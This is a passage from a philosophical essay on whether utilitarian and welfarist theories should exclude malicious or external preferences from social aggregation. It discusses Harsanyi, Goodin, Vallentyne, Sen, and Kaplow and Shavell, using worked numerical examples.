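The image adds little to the premises, but it suggests a reply to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's objection to Dworkin's similar rule. According to Chang, Hart suggested that ignoring some of a person's preferences undercounts him and so denies him equal concern. Harsanyi could answer that Carl's health, business and friendships all count as much as anyone else's. This is more convincing for someone like Carl, who has plenty of other interests, than for a man who has built his life around revenge, because the community would ignore most of what that man cares about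 even though he remained a member.

### What happens to the two theorems

Harsanyi also had a formal case for adding up utilities, consisting mainly of two theorems. Each theorem uses a premise to tie the sum to people's own preferences, and censoring some preferences changes that premise.

The impartial observer theorem begins with a choice between societies. A millionaire who favours capitalism because it made him rich is expressing a personal preference. If he would still favour it with an equal chance of landing in any position, rich or poor, he is making a moral judgement. In a society of *n* people, his chance of each position is 1/*n*. A rational chooser maximizes expected utility, so he ranks societies by

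$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} U_j$$

This is average utility, which gives the same ranking as the total when the population is fixed.

The observer has to imagine having each person's tastes as well as his circumstances, since someone who hates fish would otherwise misjudge a fish-lover's dinner. Harsanyi called this requirement the principle of acceptance. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, defines it precisely as the condition that the observer prefers being person *j* in situation *x* to being person *j* in situation *y* if and only if *j* himself prefers *x* to *y*.

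An observer who followed this principle would side with the 150 sadists, as Hare's archangel does. Their gains exceed the victim's loss by 5 units, so an observer with an equal chance of being any of the 151 people expects to gain 5/151 of a unit. To get the opposite answer, Harsanyi must let the observer take on everything about a sadist except the sadism. Only the victim's loss of 10 units would then count, and the observer would expect to lose 10/151 of a unit.

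The observer's ignorance gives him no reason to exclude sadistic preferences. Mongin distinguishes sympathy, where another person's situation affects one's own welfare, from empathy, the ability to understand that person, which doesn't imply benevolence. He places Harsanyi's account firmly under empathy. An observer with perfect empathy knows exactly how much the sadists enjoy themselves. When he refuses to side with them, he is relying on the "moral sympathy" that Harsanyi introduces separately. The philosopher Eric Rakowski objected that utilitarianism abandons its motivating idea if it excludes external preferences. Chang concedes this if the idea is that morality consists of whatever self-interested people would choose without knowing who they were. He prefers to start from an observer committed to equal concern for everyone, but that commitment is a moral ideal, and choice under ignorance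 was supposed to yield moral conclusions without one.

Mongin also shows that the theorem gives everyone the same ranking only if all observers compare lives in the same way, an assumption he thinks Harsanyi fails to justify. Censoring gives observers another way to disagree, because one who takes out envy will average different numbers from one who leaves it in.

The aggregation theorem does without the equal chances. Harsanyi assumes that everyone's personal preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and so do the moral preferences of whoever is judging. He adds the stronger version of the Pareto principle, under which one person's preference is enough if nobody has the opposite one. From these assumptions he proves that the judge must rank outcomes by

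$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j U_j, \qquad a_j > 0$$

A further axiom, symmetry, requires the judge to treat everyone's utility alike, which makes all the weights equal. Harsanyi considered these assumptions almost trivial. But Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980) remark in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism* that nothing in their own version of his framework prevents personal preferences from being malevolent.

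Carl and Dora show where the trouble starts. Their censored total is $w_C + w_D$. We get the same total if we count all of Carl's preferences, hatred included, and multiply Dora's utility by 1.5:

$$(w_C - 0.5\,w_D) + 1.5\,w_D = w_C + w_D$$

With the shop open this gives 4 + 1.5 × 12 = 22, and with it closed 13 + 1.5 × 4 = 19, the same totals as when Carl's hatred had zero weight. Leaving out his hatred is therefore equivalent to counting it and giving Dora extra weight. Both weights are positive, so the Pareto principle still holds for their actual preferences, but symmetry fails because the weights are unequal.

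Harsanyi's censored total can also violate the Pareto principle if enough people hate one another. Suppose a town has 201 people, each with a coefficient of −0.01 on the welfare of each of the others. If everyone loses one unit of welfare, each person loses one unit of utility directly but gains 0.01 × 200 = 2 units from the neighbours' losses. Everyone's utility rises by one, so all 201 prefer this outcome, and the Pareto principle requires the judge to call it an improvement. But the censored total falls by 201. Harsanyi would have to side with that total against a unanimous town, which is a real drawback because none of the residents wants to be protected.

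To keep the theorem, Harsanyi must read "prefers" in the Pareto principle as "would prefer if the antisocial part were taken out", and apply symmetry to utilities censored in the same way. The proof still works if the censored preferences also satisfy the axioms of rational choice. But this Pareto principle is no longer almost trivial. Anyone who thinks malice should count will reject it, so it can't help persuade them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that Harsanyi's work shifts the key question in ethics from whether to add up to what to add up. His theorems still support adding up censored utilities if those are the right things to add, but they give no reason to think so.

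Censoring also makes utility harder to measure. Harsanyi estimated the strength of people's preferences from the risks they would take. If someone risks his life escaping from a despotic government to go to university, we can be fairly sure that education matters a great deal to him. A persecutor may take equal risks to reach his victim, and those choices reflect his uncensored utility. The simple formula avoids this problem, because Carl's choices between gambles that leave Dora equally well off depend only on his own welfare. This method fails if his hatred affects his other preferences, for example if wine tastes better to him on days when she is miserable. A utilitarian would then have to guess what he would want without the hatred, because nobody can observe it.

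### Nelson's legitimate interests

Harsanyi listed four antisocial attitudes but gave no general test for deciding what else belonged with them, a gap he admitted in a footnote. The German philosopher Leonard Nelson, whom Harsanyi describes as a neo-Kantian utilitarian, had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests and held that we are morally obliged to respect only the legitimate ones. Excluding malice would be a special case of that principle. Harsanyi wrote that Nelson had unfortunately never offered a clear formal criterion for telling the two apart. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be "a major step forward in utilitarian moral philosophy", but left developing one for another occasion.

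Without such a theory, people can dispute the borderline cases on the list, and envy is an obvious candidate for removal. The exclusions could also be circular. If an interest is illegitimate whenever it would be wrong to satisfy it, we need to know what is wrong before we add anything up, but we were supposed to learn that from the sum.

Harsanyi later adopted a simpler rule that excludes all external preferences from social utility. *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* states this rule and cites a 1986 paper of his in support. According to Chang, he also endorsed Dworkin's version of the rule, which excludes even altruistic preferences, in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences*. In the formula, every coefficient becomes zero and only each person's *w* remains. In 1977, he had let people's personal preferences give extra weight to their families and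 friends.

The argument from goodwill can't justify this change, because goodwill toward Dora's sister gives us reason to help her help Dora. The better argument is about equality. Suppose Dora has ten friends with coefficients of 0.2 toward her and five enemies with coefficients of −0.2, while nobody in town has feelings about a newcomer. As with the crowd's victim, the weight of each person's welfare is 1 plus everyone else's coefficients toward that person.

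| Preferences that count | Weight of Dora's welfare | Weight of the newcomer's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 1 |
| All except antisocial ones | 3 | 1 |
| None about other people | 1 | 1 |

If a scarce medicine would do the newcomer 10 units of good and Dora 4, a utilitarian who included every preference would count 10 for the newcomer and 8 for Dora, and give it to the newcomer. Leaving out only the antisocial preferences raises Dora's total to 12, so she gets the medicine instead. Harsanyi's original rule therefore protects people from their enemies but leaves those without friends at a disadvantage, and it can make that disadvantage worse. Under his later rule, the newcomer gets the medicine by 10 to 4.

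The later rule seems to conflict with his reasons for counting preferences at all. In the same paper, he argues against happiness theories on the ground that parents who sacrifice for their children mainly want the children, not themselves, to be happy. In a note, he then excludes such wishes from social utility. Harsanyi could keep both claims by distinguishing a person's own utility from the utility counted in the social sum, since he doesn't insist on removing external preferences from each individual's own utility function. A mother's hopes for her child could then be part of her own good without giving the child extra weight in the sum.

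Excluding all external preferences provides the formal test that Nelson's theory lacked, and removes the need for a list of antisocial attitudes. But it doesn't separate legitimate interests from illegitimate ones. It excludes the sister's kindness, which Nelson would hardly have called illegitimate, and counts a thief's wish for someone else's wallet, because the thief wants the money for himself.

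## Should a filter work on preferences or on outcomes?

Harsanyi's rule is an input filter because it excludes malicious preferences before adding up the rest. A society could instead use an output filter, adding up every preference and then refusing to act on the worst results. Most legal rights, such as freedom of worship, are output filters. Goodin (1995) compares the two methods in *Laundering preferences*, an essay first published in 1986.

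Suppose a town can persecute a minority (X), build a road through the minority's district (Y), or build the road elsewhere (Z). The scores are as follows:

| Option | Ordinary preferences | Malice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: persecution | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Y: road through the district | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Z: road elsewhere | 60 | 0 | 60 |

With no filter, the town chooses X. If a right forbids X, the town chooses Y over Z by 70 to 60. This prevents the persecution, but the road still goes through the minority's district because malice counts. An input filter that leaves out malice leads to Z, the option that ordinary preferences alone favour. A partial discount can lead to any of the three. If malice counts at a fraction *d* of its strength, X scores 100*d*, Y scores 50 + 20*d* and Z scores 60. The town then chooses Z when *d* is below one half, Y when it is between one half and five eighths,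 and X when it is above five eighths.

Applying the output filter first makes no difference. The town could strike X off the agenda before anyone votes, but malice would still affect the votes on Y and Z. It could also strike off every option that people might want out of malice, including Y, but this would stop legitimate reasons for wanting Y from counting too. Suppose engineers discover that Z crosses a marsh, and its score drops to 45. Ordinary preferences now favour Y by 50 to 45, but a town that had banned all roads through the district couldn't build Y, the better road. Goodin makes both points in a footnote to explain why an early output filter is not an input filter.

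Input filters can also let persecution through. Suppose the majority would get the minority's land under X, and that greed for it adds 70 points of ordinary preference. X then beats Z by 70 to 60 even with all the malice left out, and only a ban on persecution can stop it. Goodin accepts that output filters may be a useful second line of defence.

He also describes the difference in terms of reasons. An output filter bars officials from doing something. An input filter gives them what the philosopher Joseph Raz called an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Grill (2015), in *Antipaternalism as a Filter on Reasons*, later interpreted opposition to paternalism similarly, as a doctrine that stops certain facts from serving as reasons.

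Rights can also restrict inputs. Goodin thinks they seldom do, but T. M. Scanlon, in an essay that Nino (1992) reprints in *Rights*, observes that limits on authority often restrict the grounds on which people may act, not just what they may do. His example is freedom of expression. A right of this kind could let the town build a road through the minority's district to avoid a marsh, but not to spite the people who live there.

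### Respect and being outvoted

Goodin's first complaint about relying on rights is that it is hard to say which options to forbid. A familiar answer is to protect actions that affect only the person who does them, but almost everything people do affects someone else. John Stuart Mill instead protects acts that don't interfere with other people's interests, or at least with those interests that ought to count as rights. This is circular if the private sphere of protected acts is supposed to explain which rights people have.

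Goodin's more important complaint is about respect. A government can insult people by its attitudes as well as by its actions. If officials count the majority's delight in persecution as 100 points in favour of a policy, he thinks they have already degraded the minority, even if a right then rules the policy out. Avoiding that insult requires an input filter, which excludes such preferences before officials add them up.

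Hart's *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), which Nino also reprints, contains a possible reply, though Hart aimed it at Dworkin. Dworkin held that a government fails to treat people as equals when it lets the majority's external preferences defeat them. Hart thought the losers might be told only that "You and your supporters are too few", and that they may win later if they persuade more people. In England, campaigners for the freedom to have homosexual relationships lost several times before Parliament changed the law in 1967. Hart suggested that the disinterested support of heterosexual liberals may have been decisive, and asked how anyone could complain that counting those liberals' preferences was unfair.

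This is convincing when people disagree about how to live, but less so when they are malicious. A minority that suffered under X would learn that it had lost a vote and also that its suffering had counted in favour of the winning option. Hart himself says that Dworkin must really object to the content of hostile preferences, not merely to the fact that they concern other people. Goodin's filter fits this objection better than Dworkin's, because it excludes preferences on the grounds that they are perverse.

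The argument from respect still does not justify giving malicious preferences zero weight. If the problem is that people feel humiliated, a utilitarian can count their humiliation as another harm, which the preferences of a large enough crowd could outweigh. The argument also seems to depend on publicity. If an official privately counts malicious preferences, finds that Z wins anyway and never tells anyone, the official has not made the minority feel anything. Goodin could reply that the official's attitude is disrespectful in itself, but he would then be relying on a moral claim about respect rather than on anyone's preferences.

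### Five grounds, tested on a sadist

A utilitarian who uses an input filter has to justify leaving some preferences out. Goodin finds five justifications that don't bring in outside values, treating facts about why people want things as information about their utility. These justifications are easiest to judge against a hard case, so suppose that Edgar is a committed sadist. He is calm and well informed, enjoys humiliating people, and is glad to be the sort of man who does.

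The first ground is that people's choices can fail to reflect their preferences. People choose in ignorance, because of how a question is worded, or to avoid responsibility. A government may serve them better by correcting for this. Edgar's choices reflect his preferences accurately, so there is nothing to correct. For other people, such as any Slovak students held back by scruples, a correction might even add malicious preferences to the sum.

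The second is reciprocal forbearance. People often agree not to harm one another because each would lose more as a victim than he would gain as an aggressor, and Goodin thinks they might likewise agree to give up their meddlesome preferences. Suppose Edgar would gain 4 units by tormenting a neighbour and lose 10 if the neighbour tormented him. Both do better under a pact if each can hurt the other, but if the neighbour is too weak to hurt Edgar, Edgar would give up 4 units and get nothing in return.

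Goodin would also accept a merely hypothetical agreement, and Edgar might well agree if he didn't know how strong he was going to be. But ignorance doesn't always help the victim, since an observer with an equal chance of being anyone would side with the 150 mild sadists. Goodin himself later says there are "persistent minorities" whose forbearance the majority will never need. He thinks only moral principle can explain why majorities put up with rules that protect these minorities.

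The third ground is that people have preferences about their own preferences. A man may be cruel and hate himself for it. Goodin would count only the preferences the man wishes he had, which excludes the cruelty by the man's own standards. In a footnote he admits that if preferences differ only in strength, a strong cruel urge should outweigh a weak wish to be rid of it. To favour the weak wish, he has to appeal to something else, such as the man's self-respect.

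Edgar has no such wish. This ground for exclusion can also favour malicious preferences. A member of a racist movement might suddenly pity one of its victims and be ashamed of this as a weakness. If we count only the preferences he wants to have, we exclude his pity but still count his hatred.

The fourth ground concerns preferences that people have without admitting it. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives the example of a driver who knows the risks and still won't fasten his seat belt. His plans and commitments imply that he wants to stay alive and healthy, so a government may act on that deeper preference and disregard what he says about the belt.

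Goodin applies this to sadists using a paradox that Jon Elster found in Hegel. A master who regards his slave as cattle gets only work from the slave's submission, because recognition is worth having only from a person. Similarly, Goodin argues, a sadist enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognizes the man's greater dignity. If public policy reduced men to the level of dogs, the sadist would lose what he enjoyed. Goodin concludes that the sadist's cruelty implies a preference that public policy respect his victims' dignity, and that the government should act on this preference even while he demands the opposite.

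This ingenious argument depends heavily on what the sadist enjoys. One who simply likes causing pain might be happy with the dog. Edgar does want to humiliate people, but custom or the victim's own pride may supply all the dignity that requires, whatever the government does. He might enjoy a persecution most if the victims had been respected citizens until the week before. At most, the argument shows that he needs people in general to keep their standing, and he could consistently want a law that respects everybody with an exception for the woman next door.

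The fifth ground applies to Edgar whatever he is like, because it comes from the reasons for adding up preferences. Goodin cites Harsanyi's argument from sympathy and adds that respecting people's choices commits us to respecting their dignity, which limits the choices we have to respect. He compares this with Mill's argument that if we respect people's choices because we value their freedom, that gives us no reason to let a man sell himself into slavery.

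The first four grounds depend on contingent facts about the sadist's psychology or, for forbearance, his power, so they can't justify excluding malice as such. They may still exclude a good deal of real malice, because most people who wish others harm are more confused, more vulnerable or more ashamed than Edgar. The fifth ground can justify excluding malice as such, which is why Chang relies on it, but unlike the first four it isn't based on the sadist's own preferences. It persuades only people who already accept its view of why preferences matter. Someone who added up preferences just to keep the peace might see no reason to ignore Edgar, and good reason to count the preferences of many people like him.

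### When nobody pays for the malice

In *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, Vallentyne (1991) replies to both sides by giving suspect preferences a restricted role. He treats laundering as one way to produce cleaned-up utilities, but he doesn't let those utilities alone decide the outcome. His procedure for a utilitarian has three steps.

1. Find the option or options with the highest total once suspect preferences have gone.
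2. Rule out any option that leaves someone worse off, by that person's full preferences, than all the options from step 1 would.
3. Choose the remaining option with the highest total of full preferences, malice included.

In Vallentyne's example, Robert chooses music for himself and Maria. Robert gets 60 units from listening to either disco or opera. Maria gets 60 from disco and nothing from opera, but Robert gets another 60 from making her sit through music she dislikes. If all these units count, the two options tie at 120. Vallentyne picks disco, because opera would deprive Maria of 60 units just to indulge Robert.

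Now suppose Maria has a meddlesome wish that Robert listen to opera, worth 70 units to her. Opera gives Robert 120 and Maria 70, whereas disco gives them 60 each. An input filter that left out both suspect wishes would still select disco, even though Robert and Maria are the only people involved and both prefer opera. Vallentyne chooses opera, because satisfying these wishes leaves nobody worse off.

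Under his rule, the 201 mutually hostile townspeople would also get the general loss they all preferred, whereas Harsanyi's censored total went against their preference. In the road example, the town chooses Z, as it would with an input filter, provided that at least one member of the minority would be worse off under X and at least one under Y. The rule therefore protects victims and respects unanimity, and neither Goodin's filter nor a simple discount can always do both.

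It has a drawback, which Vallentyne describes in an appendix. Suppose three people care only about how much more money they have than whoever has the least.

| Option | Robert | Maria | Sue | Total money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $60 | $60 | $60 | $180 |
| Robert ahead | $60 | $40 | $30 | $130 |
| Sue ahead | $40 | $40 | $70 | $150 |

If cleaned-up utility is just money, the equal split is best at step 1. Nobody enjoys it, because nobody is ahead, so neither of the other options makes anyone worse off by their own standards. At step 3 the rule picks "Robert ahead", where the leads over Sue add up to 40. If the equal split becomes impossible, "Sue ahead" is best at step 1. Sue would be worse off under "Robert ahead" than under "Sue ahead", so the rule switches to "Sue ahead". Removing an option that the rule had rejected therefore changes its choice.

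Vallentyne thinks this is acceptable, because any limit on what people must sacrifice will plausibly depend on the alternatives. The first choice is more troubling than the switch, because following his rule when an equal split is available destroys $50, including half of Sue's money, so that Robert can enjoy being ahead. Sue can't complain by the standard of her own preferences, but people who doubt that such preferences should count will think the rule fails to protect her.

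### Do voters launder their own preferences?

Officials may not have to do all the laundering. Goodin argues that people suppress some of their own preferences when they make decisions together. Anthropologists in Thailand found that villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and that community-oriented values mattered more as a meeting went on. American voters seem to respond more to the state of the national economy than to their own finances. People also support projects that will pay off only after they are dead, although a purely selfish person would discount future benefits at least by his own risk of dying.

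Goodin's explanation starts from how unlikely a single vote is to decide an election. In a comparison he quotes, the voter is more likely to die on the way to the polls. It therefore makes no sense to vote for personal gain from the result. People who vote must get something else out of it, such as the satisfaction of taking a moral stand, and so they vote on principle.

This is evidence that voters suppress selfish preferences, but a utilitarian wants to count them. Much of the ordinary support for Y and Z presumably comes from people who want a shorter drive. If they set that preference aside and voted on principles that included the belief that the minority deserves to suffer, the total could be worse than if they had suppressed nothing. Goodin concedes that "principled malevolence" would not be filtered out.

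Goodin notes that people may behave more fanatically in politics than in private because, if one vote hardly affects the result, a voter loses as little by voting hatefully as by voting generously. Discussion probably does more good than voting. In the Slovak experiment, students were much less destructive when their group had to discuss the choice and agree, as in a village meeting, than when each member chose in secret, as in a ballot.

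Goodin leaves the remaining malice to policy-makers. He admits that this is a kind of paternalism, but he thinks elections can keep it in check. His reason is that voters will eventually be grateful to officials who served their deeper preferences, but Edgar won't be.

In practice, Goodin proposes only a modest extension of the limits that legislatures already place on what their members may say. When he wrote, the British House of Commons prohibited seditious language and disrespectful use of the Queen's name, and members of the US Congress could not speak disparagingly about any state of the Union. He would protect citizens and groups of citizens in the same way, so that nobody could defend a bill in the chamber by abusing a minority. Racist bills could still pass, and their sponsors could still boast about their motives outside the chamber. He calls the rule "little more than a polite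 fiction", but he thinks such gestures matter a great deal to people's self-respect.

Dworkin had objected that legislators who ignored their constituents' external preferences would lose their seats. Goodin answers that under his rule they could still vote exactly as their constituents wished. But then the rule isn't an input filter by his own definition. The town's representatives could choose Y because of its 20 points of malice while talking only about traffic. The minority would hear fewer insults but still get the road, and some of the best evidence of why Y had won would be lost.

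### What officials can see

Output filters don't require such evidence. A judge who enforces a ban on persecution has to decide whether X is persecution, but not why anyone wants it. An official who applies an input filter has to know how much of each score comes from malice. If he can identify only 45% of the malice, he scores X at 55, Y at 61 and Z at 60, and sends the road through the minority's district. A ban on X rules out X even if he can't identify any malice.

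He can't ask people either, because they have a reason to disguise their malice once they know it doesn't count. Some motives may also be impossible to separate. Vallentyne acknowledges that there may be no fact about what a person's utility would be without the malice. Hart discusses Dworkin's example of a white man who wants to spend his time in all-white company. This is a preference about his own life, but he may have it only because he is prejudiced against black people.

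Dworkin would exclude external preferences in principle, but he defends rights for a practical reason. As Chang explains, a democracy can't tell from people's votes which parts of their preferences are personal and which are external. But it can predict where external preferences are likely to decide the outcome, such as on speech or sexual conduct, and take those decisions away from the majority.

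Hart found this paradoxical, because it implies that people have fewer rights as their society becomes more tolerant. He added that such rights give no protection against a tyrant who never claimed to be following a majority or promoting the general welfare. The second point is a fair criticism of Dworkin's argument as a general theory of rights, but the first need not worry a utilitarian much. In a tolerant town X would score close to zero, so keeping the ban would sacrifice almost nothing, and the ban would still be in place if the hostility returned.

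A utilitarian who thinks malice shouldn't count therefore has reason to use both kinds of filter. The input filter identifies Z as the best option, and a right protects the minority from the worst option when nobody can tell how much of the vote is malice. Officials can sometimes filter inputs without examining motives. The town's planner could estimate journey times, noise and the number of homes each route would destroy, without asking residents which route they preferred. His total would then leave out their malice, but it would also leave out anything else they cared about that he hadn't thought to measure.

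## Does exclusion give up preference-based welfarism?

Unlike the planner who estimated journey times without asking residents what they wanted, a utilitarian who excludes malice does consider people's preferences, but he ignores some of them. Critics object that his theory no longer rests on people's preferences, because something else decides which ones count.

Under welfarism, two outcomes *y* and *z* are equally good if every person *i* has the same utility in both, so that $U_i(y) = U_i(z)$. Anyone who ranks *y* higher because *z* contains sadistic pleasure is relying on something besides how much utility each person has.

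### Sen's torture case

Amartya Sen described such a pair of outcomes in 1979, in an article that Chang discusses. A society has two members, and person 2 is the richer. The government can leave things as they are (*x*), move some of person 2's wealth to person 1 (*y*), or let person 1 torture person 2, which he enjoys (*z*). Each person's utility is the same under *y* as under *z*, and both options raise the total. These numbers fit the description:

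| Outcome | Person 1's utility | Person 2's utility | Total | Total without sadistic pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*: no change | 4 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| *y*: redistribution | 7 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| *z*: torture | 7 | 8 | 15 | 12 |

Person 1 enjoys the torture but would get no pleasure from seeing person 2 taxed. A single coefficient of concern can't represent this, because it would apply to everything person 2 loses, whatever the cause.

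A utilitarian who counts all utility is indifferent between redistribution and torture, and prefers either to no change. One who excludes sadistic pleasure ranks redistribution first, no change second and torture last. Sen thought a theory should distinguish redistribution from torture, and concluded that welfarism was mistaken. A utilitarian who agrees with him about torture must either accept that conclusion or show that it doesn't follow.

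Giving sadism a reduced weight, instead of excluding it, is still incompatible with welfarism as Sen defines it. In his lecture *Equality of What?* (1979), Sen discusses John Rawls's claim that pleasure in other people's deprivation is wrong in itself. He points out that a critic of welfarism needn't go that far, and need only disregard such pleasures or value them less than equally intense pleasures from food or work. At half weight, the torture outcome scores 13.5 and still ranks below redistribution.

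In this example, person 2 has the same utility in *y* and *z*, so, oddly, she doesn't care whether the government taxes her (*y*) or lets person 1 torture her (*z*). Either the torture is mild or the tax is ruinous. Readers who object to *z* may be imagining a victim who would much rather pay the tax, but then her utility would be lower in *z*, and a welfarist could also prefer redistribution. The example counts against welfarism only for someone who still prefers *y* after accepting that the victim is indifferent.

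### What the replies concede

Goodin objects to Sen's phrase "non-utility information". In a passage Chang quotes, he says that facts about why people want things are "still very much information about individual utilities." It is a fact about person 1's utility that three units of it come from torture, but welfarism as Sen defines it allows only facts about how much utility each person has. Goodin can still say that social decisions should respond to what people want, though he has to concede that they shouldn't depend only on how much people want it.

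That is a large concession, because a government could describe many prejudices as facts about the sources of utility. A government that discounted the comfort people found in a minority religion would also be using information about why they were satisfied. Goodin needs a further argument about why we add up preferences at all in order to distinguish sadistic pleasure from that comfort.

Chang accepts the objection. He says that a theory that considers the source of utility is neither utilitarian nor welfarist in Sen's sense. It is still consequentialist, because it judges policies by the states of affairs they lead to. He would design rights as institutions that are likely to bring about good states of affairs. But he needs another reason to care about preferences, because someone who would let people go hungry to preserve cathedrals for their own sake can also be a consequentialist. Chang's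 reason is an ideal of equal concern and respect, which he doesn't derive from anyone's preferences.

One can also keep welfarism by defining welfare to exclude malice. If sadistic pleasure adds nothing to person 1's welfare, his welfare is 7 under redistribution and 4 under torture. The outcomes no longer tie, and a welfarist may prefer redistribution. But person 1's welfare then no longer matches his preferences, since he is indifferent between the two outcomes. Sen distinguishes these two ways of rejecting utility-based welfarism. One can deny that utility measures a person's well-being, or accept that it does but deny that well-being is all that matters morally.

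The new definition has an awkward consequence for welfarists who give priority to the worse off. In *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2000) note that ignoring a sadist's satisfactions makes him look worse off than he feels. In the torture outcome, person 1 would count as having 4 units instead of 7. An egalitarian might therefore send him more money, and he could spend some of it on sadism.

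### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

A utilitarian might accept that excluding malice makes him a non-welfarist. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, argue against non-welfarism with a theorem about social welfare functions that assign a number to each complete description of the world. If the number depends on anything besides individuals' utilities, and varies continuously with the amount of some good, the function will sometimes rank one outcome above another that everybody prefers, which violates even the weak Pareto principle.

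The proof is short. Let $S$ be the number that the function assigns.

1. If $S$ depends on more than utilities, there are two outcomes *y* and *z* in which everyone has the same utility, but $S(y) > S(z)$.
2. Add a small amount $\varepsilon$ of some good to each person's share in *z*, and call the result $z_\varepsilon$. If everyone benefits from the addition, everyone prefers $z_\varepsilon$ to *z*, and therefore also to *y*.
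3. If $S$ is continuous in that good, a small enough $\varepsilon$ raises $S$ by less than the gap between $S(z)$ and $S(y)$. So $S(y) > S(z_\varepsilon)$, although everyone prefers $z_\varepsilon$.

In Sen's example, suppose each person also gets a treat worth 0.1 if the torture goes ahead. Their utilities are then 7.1 and 8.1, and both prefer torture with a treat to redistribution. But if the sadistic pleasure is excluded, torture with a treat totals 12.2 and redistribution totals 15. A utilitarian who excludes sadism would therefore choose redistribution, against the preferences of both the victim and the torturer.

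Continuity matters only in the third step. Without it, the social value of the torture outcome could jump from 12 to more than 15 as soon as the treats arrived, however small they were. Kaplow and Shavell think that nobody who took fairness seriously would accept such a jump. Their proof requires only that fairness have some finite weight, so it would still work even if a unit of savings could outweigh a trillion units of unfairness.

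Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, replies with a counterexample that drops continuity. A welfarist could add a fairness principle that only breaks ties. A utilitarian, for instance, could rank outcomes by total utility, with malice included, and choose the less sadistic of two outcomes when their totals were exactly equal. He would then prefer redistribution to torture in Sen's case without violating the Pareto principle. This refutes Kaplow and Shavell's claim in its unqualified form, but it wouldn't help anyone who wanted to protect victims. The same utilitarian would let the 150 sadists have their victim, because the totals in that case aren't equal.

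### Two enemies

Excluding malice can also violate the Pareto principle without any help from Sen's example, as the town of 201 hostile people showed. Two people are enough if they hate each other sufficiently. Suppose that Frank and Gus are the only users of a footbridge, and that each has a coefficient of −2 toward the other. If the council closes the bridge, each loses one unit of self-regarding welfare. The change in each man's full utility is

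$$-1 + (-2)(-1) = +1$$

Both men therefore want the bridge closed. Closing it would raise the sum of their full utilities by 2 but lower the censored sum by 2. A council that ignored their malice would keep the bridge open against the wishes of the only people who use it.

The same thing would happen with any other proposal they agreed on. Their full utilities add up to

$$(w_F - 2w_G) + (w_G - 2w_F) = -(w_F + w_G)$$

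so the censored total is the full total with its sign reversed. Whenever both men prefer something, a utilitarian who excludes malice has to oppose it.

Hatred this strong is presumably rare. If two people have negative coefficients *a* and *b* toward each other, then as long as *ab* isn't exactly 1, their censored total is

$$w_1 + w_2 = \frac{(1-b)\,U_1 + (1-a)\,U_2}{1-ab}$$

Both numerators are positive weights on full utility, so the total agrees with the two people's shared preferences whenever *ab* is less than 1 and conflicts with them only when *ab* is greater than 1. For Frank and Gus, *ab* is 4. If Gus's coefficient were −0.4, *ab* would be 0.8 and there would be no conflict. In a crowd, milder hatred is enough to cause a conflict, as it was in the town.

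The formula also helps with a later dispute about the theorem. For Carl and Dora, it gives the same weights as before, 1 on his full utility and 1.5 on hers. As long as their coefficients stay fixed, a utilitarian can calculate the weighted total from their utilities alone, so he isn't using non-utility information in the way the proof requires. In a comment on the theorem, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) objected that social choice theorists also expect a welfarist to apply the same function of utilities whatever preferences people have. In reply, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed that many theorists define welfarism this way, but said that their theorem was about decisions within a single society, where familiar ideas of fairness already depend on more than utility.

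Leaving out Carl's malice passes the test for a single society but fails the stricter one. Dora's utility gets a weight of 1.5 only because Carl's coefficient is −0.5. If he came to hate her twice as much, the weight would rise to 2. So even when exclusion respects the Pareto principle, the utilitarian has to know where people's utility comes from to set the weights.

Kaplow and Shavell have a simpler argument that doesn't need continuity. If everyone is in the same position, a policy that lowers total well-being lowers everyone's by the same amount. Frank and Gus are in this position, and so are people who face equal risks. Suppose that 151 mild sadists could draw lots to decide which of them the others would torment. With the earlier numbers, each would expect to gain 5/151 of a unit, so all of them would favour the draw, but a utilitarian who excluded malice would forbid it.

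Kaplow and Shavell give such cases special importance because the Golden Rule and choice without knowing one's own position both require treating people as if they were similarly placed. But the 151 sadists agree only until they draw lots. The loser then has to be held to a bargain that benefits all the others at her expense, and some people will doubt that her earlier consent is enough to justify this.

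### Barry on objectionable preferences

Sen had already argued in 1970 that liberals must sometimes reject the Pareto principle. In his example, which Chang describes, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude would rather not read it, and a lewd man would like to. If only their preferences about their own reading counted, the lewd man would get the book. But the prude can't bear the thought of him enjoying it, and the lewd man would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more than the novel. So both prefer that the prude, not the lewd man, read it. Sen thought a liberal should sometimes refuse to treat such an outcome as an improvement.

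The political philosopher Brian Barry discussed the example in a 1986 essay on objectionable preferences and denied that any liberal principle would rule out the exchange. On his view, liberals protect a private sphere against "unwanted interference", but not against "use in trading with others". The prude may agree to read the book if the lewd man agrees not to, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard had proposed in 1974. The lewd man's motive is unpleasant, but the only person it could hurt has accepted the deal.

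Sen replied that the question was whether the two men would seek such a contract, not whether anyone would stop them. The lewd man might want the prude to squirm and still think that other people's reading was none of his business. Chang answers that if the lewd man turned the contract down for that reason, he would not prefer it all things considered. The two men would then no longer be unanimous, so the Pareto principle would not apply.

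Barry didn't think that every preference should influence a utilitarian's judgement. He remarked that it would be "rather eccentric" for a utilitarian to factor Barry's opinion about social welfare into his own. People with hostile opinions can be free to make agreements with anyone willing, even if their opinions give a government no reason to act.

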